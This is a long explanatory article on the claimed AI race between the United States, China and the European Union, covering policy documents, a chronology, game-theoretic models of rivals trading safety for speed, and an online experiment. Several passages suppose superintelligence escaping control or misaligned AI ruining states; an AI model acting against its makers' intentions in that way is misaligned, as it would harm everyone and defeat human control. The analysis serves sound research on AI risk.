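# Competition between the United States, the European Union and China over AI

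## The claim of an AI race and the parties to it

The claim of an AI race is that states or companies are competing to be first to reach more capable or more widely used artificial intelligence (AI), and that each speeds up because the others do. Most people who use the phrase have the United States and China in mind. The European Union builds far less of the technology than either, but it has a large market and writes rules that foreign companies must follow to sell there. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, called AI "a new focus of international competition" in a 2017 plan, available in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The White House opened *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) by declaring the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance".

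Critics say the race pushes governments to relax their rules and developers to release systems sooner, with weaker safeguards against harm (testing, staged release, access limits, monitoring and legal duties). Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, adds that the rest of the world has little say in how companies build and test the technology or how governments control it. Other critics question how real the race is, including Liu and Widder (2026) in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*.

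### Five claims in one

The usual argument bundles five claims, and each can be true or false:

1. States compete with one another over AI.
2. Competition makes developers release AI systems sooner.
3. Faster release weakens safeguards.
4. Governments relax their rules to keep up with rivals.
5. Smaller states lose influence over AI.

A person can accept one claim about an AI race without accepting the others. Two governments could compete to build chip factories for a decade without any company releasing a model sooner. Companies could also release models faster without weakening their safeguards, if testing sped up too or if customers refused to buy unreliable products. The fear that rivalry between states will cause an accident depends on several claims together: that the states compete, that their competition brings releases forward, and that the earlier releases have weaker safeguards.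 Someone who gives each of these steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the previous steps hold, should give all three together a chance of about 51 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

The US and Chinese governments both say they are competing over AI, and in a weak sense that settles the question. But in a race, the parties don't just want the same thing; each speeds up because of the other. A government that would spend just as much on AI if its rival did not exist is not racing in this sense, whatever its officials say. Vision of Humanity, a site of the Institute for Economics and Peace, describes an unresolved debate over whether talk of an "AI Cold War" reflects a contest or helped to create one. Rivals can also bargain. Donald Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in AI, yet in September 2026 his government and China's agreed to hold regular talks and open a channel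 for serious AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Rivalry can lead governments to add rules as well as remove them. American limits on selling chips to China, for example, are regulations that exist because of the rivalry. The claim about governments should therefore be read narrowly, as concerning only whether they loosen the duties that protect people from AI systems.

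Smaller states that cannot train the most capable models on their own, including middle powers such as Canada, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, could lose influence even without a race. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Adam Segal warns that middle powers may never catch up if building models keeps requiring huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital. That would be true even if the United States had no rival. A race might help some of these states, since two powers seeking partners have to offer them something.

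### Who races whom, and for what

Companies do most of the work of developing AI. By Segal's figures, American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into nondefense AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year. The difference is very large, though the two sums cover different periods and leave out military research. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which Segal calls the largest engines of AI innovation, compete for the same customers and researchers and would do so even if China had no AI industry. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could leave that rivalry unchanged. So if a company hurries a release because a nearby competitor is about to publish, that is evidence of commercial competition, and linking it to China requires a further argument.

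A government and its companies also do not always want the same thing. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Segal notes that the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk even while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran.

The prize also varies, and the White House plan covers at least four: the most powerful models, the widest adoption of AI, the manufacture of chips, and military use. These put different pressures on developers. A race for the most capable model is the most likely to shorten testing, because a few weeks can decide who holds the lead. Safeguards may be an advantage in a race for adoption, as the White House attributes slow uptake in fields such as healthcare partly to distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. A race for chips depends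 mostly on factories, machinery and electricity, and it can run for years without changing how anyone tests a model. Military competition creates a temptation to put a system into service before anyone knows how it behaves in the field, and secrecy makes this hard for outsiders to check.

The leader can also differ from one race to another. According to Vision of Humanity, the United States may be ahead in model performance and China in adoption, with 67 percent of Chinese industrial firms having deployed AI in production, against 34 percent of comparable American firms. These figures depend heavily on what a firm counts as deploying AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, makes the same point against Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who holds that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but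 asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last.

### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models existing at a given time, so a frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one now. Developers train a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through a program and adjusting its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its output. Training a model and running it for users both require compute, meaning chips and processing capacity. Compute matters so much in this competition because researchers have observed that performance improves at predictable rates as models, datasets and computing power grow, a pattern they call scaling laws.

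Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run them. According to the White House plan, startups can adapt such a model without depending on its maker, and businesses can use it without sending sensitive data to an outside company. But releasing the weights also removes some safeguards. A developer can monitor use and cut off users while the model runs only on its own servers, but it cannot do this with downloaded copies, and it cannot recall them.

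Export controls are government limits on selling or giving foreigners access to chips, equipment, models or know-how.

AGI, artificial general intelligence, is hypothetical AI that matches humans across most mental work, and superintelligence is hypothetical AI that far exceeds them. Many leaders of the frontier companies expect scaling laws to keep holding, Segal writes, in which case superintelligence could arrive within three to five years. Other researchers are more sceptical. (The White House has lately taken to calling AI in general "super intelligence", which is a different and much looser use.)

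A decisive advantage is a lead so large that rivals could no longer resist or catch up. In the usual account, a country or company gains one by using its best AI to build better AI, so that a lead of months grows until nobody can close it. If this is possible, coming second may be worth almost nothing, and a developer who believes that has a strong reason to accept risks for the sake of speed. If AI instead spreads more as electricity did, a country that is some months late loses some business and little else. Bauschard objects that people who argue from a decisive advantage seldom explain how a small edge in models becomes military domination, or why factories, energy, alliances and logistics would stop mattering. He also asks why, if AI did become strong enough to outweigh all of these, anyone should assume that the United States would still control it.

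### The three powers

The United States has the strongest position in models, computing power and money. Segal counts forty notable American models for 2024, against fifteen from China and three from Europe, and puts the American share of the world's GPU cluster performance at about 75 percent in May 2025 (GPUs are the chips on which developers train and run most AI). These figures are old for such a fast-moving field. The country also attracts the most talented researchers from abroad. Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, the historian Niall Ferguson and Lisa Klaassen of Oxford argued in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026 that the United States is short of minerals, that its electricity grid is ageing and that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is still irreplaceable. Huxiu published the essay in Chinese as *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026). The White House wants the country to have the largest AI "ecosystem",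 reasoning that whoever has it will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. It also wants allies to build on American technology.

The same three writers describe China's strengths and weaknesses as nearly the reverse. It has plenty of electricity and strong manufacturing but cannot make the most advanced chips itself. According to Segal, China had about 15 percent of GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and trains close to half of the world's top-tier researchers. Private capital is scarcer. Vision of Humanity puts investment in Chinese AI companies at $9.3 billion for 2024, less than a tenth of the American figure, and some of that came from government-backed funds. The State Council's 2017 plan had already named high-end chips and skilled people among the things China lacked. Under the plan, China was to draw level with advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs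 by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than one trillion yuan. The plan spoke of seizing a first-mover advantage, and it also called for laws, ethical norms and the means to assess AI's safety by 2025.

The European Union has customers, researchers and some industrial strengths, above all the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. It lacks frontier developers on the American or Chinese scale, and the computing power and capital to support them. Vision of Humanity puts Europe's announced investment in AI infrastructure at a little over $23 billion, compared with $114 billion for Saudi Arabia and more than $1 trillion for the United States. Segal accordingly groups the Union with India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states as "middle AI powers". These powers hope to depend less on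 Washington and Beijing by gaining an advantage in some part of the supply chain, and that spreading AI through their economies will count for as much as inventing it. Segal is unsure whether this is realistic.

### Chronology

- July 2017: China's State Council releases its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.
- October 7, 2022: The US Commerce Department restricts China's ability to buy and make advanced chips, citing their military uses, in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022).
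- November 30, 2022: OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, releases the chatbot ChatGPT.
- August 1, 2024: The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, enters into force. Its duties start to apply in stages.
- January 2025: DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, releases R1, an open-weight model. Within days Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate's Democrats, tells the chamber that people are calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957.
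- December 2025: The United States and six other countries launch Pax Silica, a grouping to secure supply chains for AI. It has 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).
- July 16, 2026: In Shanghai, China and 28 other countries sign the agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, as Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports.
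- September 2026: Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, agree on the AI talks and the incident channel.
- November 2026: Ten Pax Silica partners, India among them, sign a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, reported in Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Official plans and speeches show that governments regard themselves as competitors. They are weaker evidence of what those governments would do without competition, because people also use the word "race" to argue for funding or fewer regulations. Measurements of the gap between countries' models show how close the contest is, and repeated measurements show whether the gap is narrowing. A narrow gap is consistent with a race, but also with two industries that copy each other's published work and would have grown anyway.

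Three kinds of evidence bear on whether competition leads AI developers to move faster and weaken safeguards. Formal models represent rivals as players who trade safety for speed, and identify when cutting corners benefits them. These models can show that the argument is coherent and which assumption it depends on, but not that any actual company satisfies that assumption. Experiments can give some volunteers a rival and others none, so that any difference in risk-taking must come from the rival or from chance. However, the volunteers play for small sums and do not run AI companies. Company records cover actual developers, and release dates, testing times and changes to safety policies can reveal that a developer moved faster or dropped a precaution. The cause is harder to establish, since a company may hurry for the sake of revenue or investors without considering a competitor. The strongest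 evidence would be a record of managers shortening a test and giving a rival's release as the reason at the time.

Laws are public and dated, so anyone can check whether a duty grew or shrank, but the motive for the change is again hard to establish. The White House plan calls for removing regulation to win the race. It also quotes Vice President JD Vance's complaint that onerous rules would unfairly benefit established companies, a view someone could hold even without competition from China. The case that the race weakens regulation would be stronger if lawmakers loosened rules after a rival's advance and gave that advance as their reason, and if no other change explained the result equally well.

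Surveys record what experts and the public believe about the race. Those beliefs matter for politics, and respondents who work at AI companies may have some first-hand knowledge, but a majority expecting corners to be cut does not show that anyone is cutting them. For smaller states, the best evidence is what individual countries asked for, what they signed, and what access to chips or models they got in return. Such cases can show whether a government gained or lost room to bargain. Attributing a loss to the race would still require separating the race's effect from that of the cost of building frontier models, which would exclude most countries even without a race.

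## Formal models of rivals who trade safety for speed

Researchers who model rivals trading safety for speed use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game has players, a set of options for each, and payoffs, which are numbers that represent how much each player values each outcome.

Players are in a Nash equilibrium when none of them could do better by changing only its own choice. A game can have more than one equilibrium. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left, and also if both keep right. An equilibrium can also be bad for every player. If every developer skips its tests, a single developer that starts testing may only fall behind, so none of them starts.

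### Teams that choose their own level of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model on which much of the later work builds. In it, n teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

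The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team that goes from complete safety to none adds 1 to its score, which seldom changes who wins if μ is 10 but nearly always does if μ is 0.1.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the other teams get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Teams do not mind who wins if e = 0, and they regard a rival's success as no better than a disaster if e = 1.

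Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the truth in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. The teams are then in identical positions, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. On the other side, in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, at an expected cost of ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

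se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

This holds when μ is smaller than en. When μ is larger, no team gains by cutting corners, so every team chooses s = 1. With two teams (n = 2), μ = 1 and an enmity of e = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2 and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Adding a third team raises the risk to 67 percent. If there are only two teams and enmity is 0.5, the risk falls to zero.

### What the teams know

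A team that knows its own capability x, but not the others', chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is how strongly each team objects to another team winning. Less capable teams therefore take more risk.

If every team knows every other team's capability, only the gap Δ between the best team and the second best matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e before overtaking becomes worthwhile, and it takes full precautions once its lead is at least e.

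Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might hand out gives the overall risk of disaster. For two teams it comes to:

| Setting | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Secrecy between rivals is not necessarily safer than openness, however, because it usually means private information, with each developer knowing more about its own progress than about anyone else's. In the second row, private information is worse than public, because at low enmity a leader that is visibly well ahead has no reason to hurry. In the third row, public information is worse. With private information, only weak teams take risks, so a careless winner appears only when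 all the teams are weak, which becomes unlikely as capability counts for more. With public information, two strong teams of similar capability are enough to produce a careless winner.

The number of rivals also affects risk less consistently than the first calculation suggests. Extra teams make the race safer when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because the winner is more likely to be highly capable. At e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the risk falls from about 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five.

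These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and nobody has measured μ or e. The model is more useful for showing that less enmity always lowers the risk, as does anything that reduces the speed a team can gain by being careless.

### Luck and laggards

In the 2013 model the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states compete, and a parameter m, which they call decisiveness, sets how reliably the better performer wins. State 1, with performance k₁, beats state 2 with probability

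exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

A state that is 0.5 ahead wins 62 percent of the time when decisiveness, m, is 1 and over 99 percent of the time when m is 10. Low decisiveness would suit a technology that nobody yet knows how to build, while high decisiveness would suit one that improves on an existing design.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small gain in speed brings a larger gain in the chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high and luck matters little. States that learn where they stand may ease off if they are far apart, or drop their precautions if they are close. When luck plays a large part, the first effect outweighs the second. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the atomic bomb as an example of the harm that ignorance can do. The United States pressed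 on partly because it did not know how far Germany had got, and Einstein said afterwards that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail.

In the 2013 model, when information is public, a close race is always more dangerous than a lopsided one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that this changes when states can wait and learn to use a technology more safely. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is very weak, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. But a fairly capable laggard facing a bitter enemy will risk using a technology it does not yet understand, and in that case, catching up lowers the shared risk. An American policy of staying well ahead of China could thus make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how each government views the other's victory.

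*Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns that safety research can increase total risk. When a dangerous version of a technology becomes somewhat safer, states that had avoided it may start to use it. Economists call this risk compensation.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who consider a race inevitable often have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In that game, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The only equilibrium is for both to race, and a promise to stop is worthless because each player has a reason to break it.

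Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence between the United States and China is a different game, a trust dilemma. They illustrate it with these payoffs, given here for one of the two states:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

A state that expects its rival to hold back does best by holding back too, because mutual restraint gives it a payoff of 10 and racing alone gives it only 2. If it expects its rival to race, it should also race, for a payoff of 1 rather than 0. The game therefore has two equilibria, mutual restraint and a race, and both states prefer mutual restraint. If the payoff for racing alone were 12 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, so the disagreement over which game fits is about how much a state would gain by racing alone.

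Katzke and Futerman consider that gain low, and they argue from a premise held by supporters of a race, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival that sees it coming has reason to attack first. A system able to overwhelm any army would also be the most dangerous kind to lose control of. Whoever commanded it would have the same power over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which in the United States could end the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

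The argument works well against someone who is certain of the decisive advantage and has not considered the other consequences. It does less to show that governments are in fact in a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which the United States goes ahead because it sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it, with equally bad results, if it does not. The decision depends on what the government expects of China and of its own engineers, and an optimistic government may value winning alone well above mutual restraint.

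Even in a true trust dilemma, holding back can require a great deal of trust. With the payoffs in the table, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 2 to 9, that chance must exceed one half, although the game is still a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman therefore want a verification regime that lets each side check that the other has no superintelligence project. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyses another solution, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, on terms that both have an interest in keeping.

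### Race or pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to calculate which game the two powers are in. Two of the seven people behind the paper, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. In their model, each state either races, with a 15 percent risk that its superintelligence escapes control, or pauses to make development completely safe. They base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers, whose estimates vary widely. Four quantities then determine the outcome:

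- the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard, Δ;
- the winner's advantage, W, from 0 if losing safely is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything;
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1;
- technological uncertainty, σ (sigma), which makes the outcome depend less on the gap.

If two equally capable states have W = 1 and σ = 0.1, each has an even chance of winning when both pause. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance rises to 82 percent. This advantage leads both states to race when C is below about 1.6, a world Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. When C is between 1.6 and about 8.9, in the world they call Trust, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race. When C is above 8.9, in Safe Harmony, each pauses whatever the other does.

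The fourth world, Subversion, occurs only when there is a gap between the rivals. With Δ = 0.2 and the other values as before, the frontrunner pauses even against a racing rival once C passes about 1.4, because it still has a good chance of winning. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, so between these two values it exploits the frontrunner's caution.

The boundaries between racing and pausing move a long way when the other quantities change. For equally capable states the formulas of Roussel and colleagues give:

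| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race if C is below | Both pause regardless if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

So even a selfish state may want a moratorium. But "moratorium" is a generous word for the pause in this model, because one of the two states still wins and builds superintelligence without risk. A government that accepted a real moratorium would give up the prize, perhaps for decades, with no guarantee that anyone could ever make the technology safe.

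### Rivals who watch each other

Models in which rivals choose only once between racing and pausing leave out much of what could restrain them, since companies and governments can watch one another and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a full stop) to 1 (a race), while safety research advances at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the best AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that threshold, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike at any moment, and the risk can grow as the AI gets further ahead of safety research.

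In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If both firms slow from full speed to the speed of safety research, g, which the model calls pacing, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress still reduces its profits. The outcome depends on how these two amounts compare with the "effective hazard", the steady rate of disaster that would harm a firm's prospects as much as the actual risk of a race that starts from the safety threshold.

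With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the hazard thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5 the firms race, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium. If they also discount future profits heavily enough, a race is the only outcome even when they can threaten to punish each other. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer that both pace. But in one example from the paper, a leader facing a determined racer earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races and 0.3396 if it slows down, a small difference that is enough to keep the race going. Above 1, racing everywhere is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does.

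The leading firm slows down first. The follower keeps racing, which adds no danger while it is behind, and once it catches up, the two advance together at the speed of safety research. But the leader slows down only if its AI is not too far beyond the safety threshold. A pause does not remove the danger from systems that already exist, and if safety research needs many years to catch up, the leader prefers to keep its lead and accept the risk, which makes slowing down harder to begin late than early.

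Hidden progress also makes restraint harder, because firms that see each other's models only on release may not notice a cheat until it has built up a lead. At moderate levels of risk, pacing survives only if the delay between internal development and release is short enough. The 2013 result, in which information made matters worse, concerns a different kind of knowledge, and its teams choose only once, so they gain nothing from catching a cheat. Rivals who meet again every day can respond, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside AI companies could make that easier. A government applying this work needs to distinguish information about how close the rivals are, which may feed a race if published, from evidence that each is keeping to an agreed pace, which helps to prevent one.

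Fudenberg and Koh model firms and say only that their results might extend to the United States and China. The firms in their model care only about profit. Firms that also counted the harm to everyone else would slow down at lower levels of risk.

### Can a large enough catastrophe deter a race?

In most of these models, a worse catastrophe makes players more careful. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Two states are on the point of deploying AGI, which has value V and costs I to deploy. It is safe with probability π (pi). Otherwise it ruins both states, at a cost of D to each. The second state to arrive gets a share S of the prize, possibly nothing. The payoffs are:

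- for the leader, (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I;
- for the follower, SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. A state prefers to lead whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π). Deployment has a positive expected value only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which may be far higher. With S = 0, π = 0.8, I = 1 and D = 20, the two thresholds are 1.25 and 6.25. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". If D rises to 100, the upper threshold rises to 26.25 while the lower one stays at 1.25.

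A state that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. Suppose it thinks it would deploy safely with probability 0.8 and its rival with probability 0.7. With D = 5, the value at which it wants to deploy first drops from 1.25 to about 0.63. The more it fears a catastrophe, the sooner it acts. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of several heads of AI companies.

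The cancellation, however, depends on each state comparing only two outcomes: deploying now, or its rival deploying now at the same level of risk. Tan leaves out the possibility that both wait while safety improves, because he treats the rival's acceleration as given. He defends this as a description of the last stage of a race, and contrasts it with earlier work by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, who study states that can still choose whether to race. In their model, restraint is stable if misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, would do enough harm. The suicide region therefore fits reasonably well when two governments are each convinced that the other is about to act, but poorly when rivals can still see and respond to each other's moves.

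Tan proposes remedies that change the payoffs. If the follower receives half the prize, there is no advantage in being first. Legal liability large enough to make the leader pay for the ruin it causes would also eliminate the suicide region, but courts could not enforce it after an extinction.

### What the models take for granted

The players in all these models trade safety for speed at an assumed rate. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that accepts a 15 percent risk gains exactly 0.15 in effective capability. If a government believed it could get the same gain at a 1 percent risk, the two boundaries for equally capable states would rise from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 38 and 171, so a catastrophe would have to be about 38 times as bad as a safe victory is good before restraint became possible. This may explain why officials who talk about catastrophic risk do not behave as though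 Trust described their situation.

At other times, precautions may put a developer at little disadvantage. In the 2013 model, a leader whose position everyone knows takes full precautions if its lead is larger than the total delay the precautions cause, even when enmity is at its maximum. A developer that is two months ahead and needs three weeks for its tests has no reason to skip them. Whether real leads are that long is an empirical question.

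States are not single players either. A president thinks about the next election and a company about its next round of investment, and either may race when the country as a whole would do better to wait. Counting the firms as players can also raise the modeled risk. With no information, five teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 face an 80 percent risk of disaster, compared with 50 percent for two. But American firms probably fear one another's success less than the US government fears China's, and five teams with an enmity of 0.2 choose complete safety. The models give no reason to think that rivalry between states is more or less harmful than rivalry between firms.

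In these models, players also know the payoffs, including how bad a catastrophe would be and how much the other side wants to avoid losing, but governments know neither. Two governments that privately prefer restraint can still race if each believes that the other would never stop. Experiments can show how people behave when they have to guess the payoffs, and whether they reason their way to an equilibrium at all.

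### Would the winner gain a decisive advantage?

Most of these races have a single prize. The argument that it would be decisive starts with AI that builds better AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of this may already be visible in AI agents' work on AI engineering. A state far enough ahead might then find its enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a defence that stops every missile, and so escape the threat of nuclear retaliation.

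Katzke and Futerman point out that a leap in military power from AI has to be very fast to be decisive, since a gradual one would give rivals time to develop their own systems or to interfere. It also has to defeat nuclear deterrence. A country could be years ahead in science and industry and still be unable to attack a state that might destroy one of its cities in reply.

Sceptics doubt both conditions. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues discuss, argues that nuclear powers could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Bauschard's point about factories also applies, because somebody still has to build the new weapons. A lead in software is also easy to steal, and Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), are among those who think espionage could make any advantage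 short-lived. Katzke and Futerman add that rivals will keep up if they can steal the leader's work, and will have more reason to attack if they cannot.

AI already speeds up AI research, but nobody has shown how this would lead to the defeat of a nuclear arsenal. Rendall and colleagues reply that people are badly placed to say what a superintelligence could not do, much as gorillas could not have foreseen how humans would defeat them. That is a reason not to rule out such an advantage with confidence, but it is an equally good reason to doubt a plan that relies on one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed such a plan, in which the United States should win first and then use part of its lead to work on safety.

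If the winner's advantage is smaller than the racers suppose, the pressure to cut safeguards falls quickly. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, reducing that advantage from 1 to 0.7 halves the cost of catastrophe at which equally matched states can agree to pause. The warning about preventive war in *The Manhattan Trap* is also weaker, since a rival has less to fear from coming second. But governments' beliefs matter as much as the facts. Rendall and colleagues note that fear of a disarming first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis even if no AI could carry one out.

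## Experiments with people in simulated races

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid volunteers to race each other online in pairs, choosing between safe and unsafe development in every round. They registered two predictions before collecting data, and both failed. Volunteers who faced a maximum risk of 90 percent did not play more safely than those who faced 60 percent, and a volunteer's general willingness to take risks did not predict unsafe play. The finding that falling behind drives unsafe development comes from exploratory analyses they turned to after these predictions failed. Exploratory findings are less secure because researchers who examine data in many ways will find some patterns by chance.

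### The game

Each volunteer represented a company in a race for "technological supremacy" (the instructions did not mention AI). In each round, the two players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time and then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a company one step forward, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 units more than Safe that round, whatever the rival did, and each unit was worth two pence.

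The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and every later one, it ended with probability 0.2, for an average of nine rounds. The player with more steps won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Under the 60 percent cap, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. Losers faced no setback and kept their small earnings from the rounds.

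For players who never change their choice, the formulas of Fernández Domingos and Han give these average earnings:

| Cap on risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

Under the 10 percent cap, Unsafe is the better choice against either kind of rival. Under the two higher caps, a player does best by matching the rival's choice, so the game is a trust dilemma like the one Katzke and Futerman see between the United States and China.

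Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. After the first round, volunteers chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time under the 10 percent cap and 56 percent of the time under both higher caps. A figure caption in the paper mistakenly reverses this difference. Under the 90 percent cap, two players who always chose Safe would have earned about £1 more each than two who always chose Unsafe. The volunteers had all passed a comprehension test, but they may not have worked this out, or £1 may not have mattered much to them.

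Even the drop from 64 to 56 percent may not be due to the cap. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference is not statistically significant.

### What went with an Unsafe choice

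The regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people, from the second round onward. Players' choices were most clearly related to the rival's previous move. For a player who had just played Safe in a roughly level race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe rather than Safe (log-odds coefficients of 0.61 and 0.64 in the two fullest versions). That difference would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 percent.

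The pattern is weaker in the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs playing more riskily than others throughout. The coefficient falls to 0.28 and just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). The researchers matched players at random, so similar people were not especially likely to be paired, and some reaction to the rival is still the most likely explanation. But each choice depended on everything that had happened in the race, so the regressions cannot isolate the effect of a single move.

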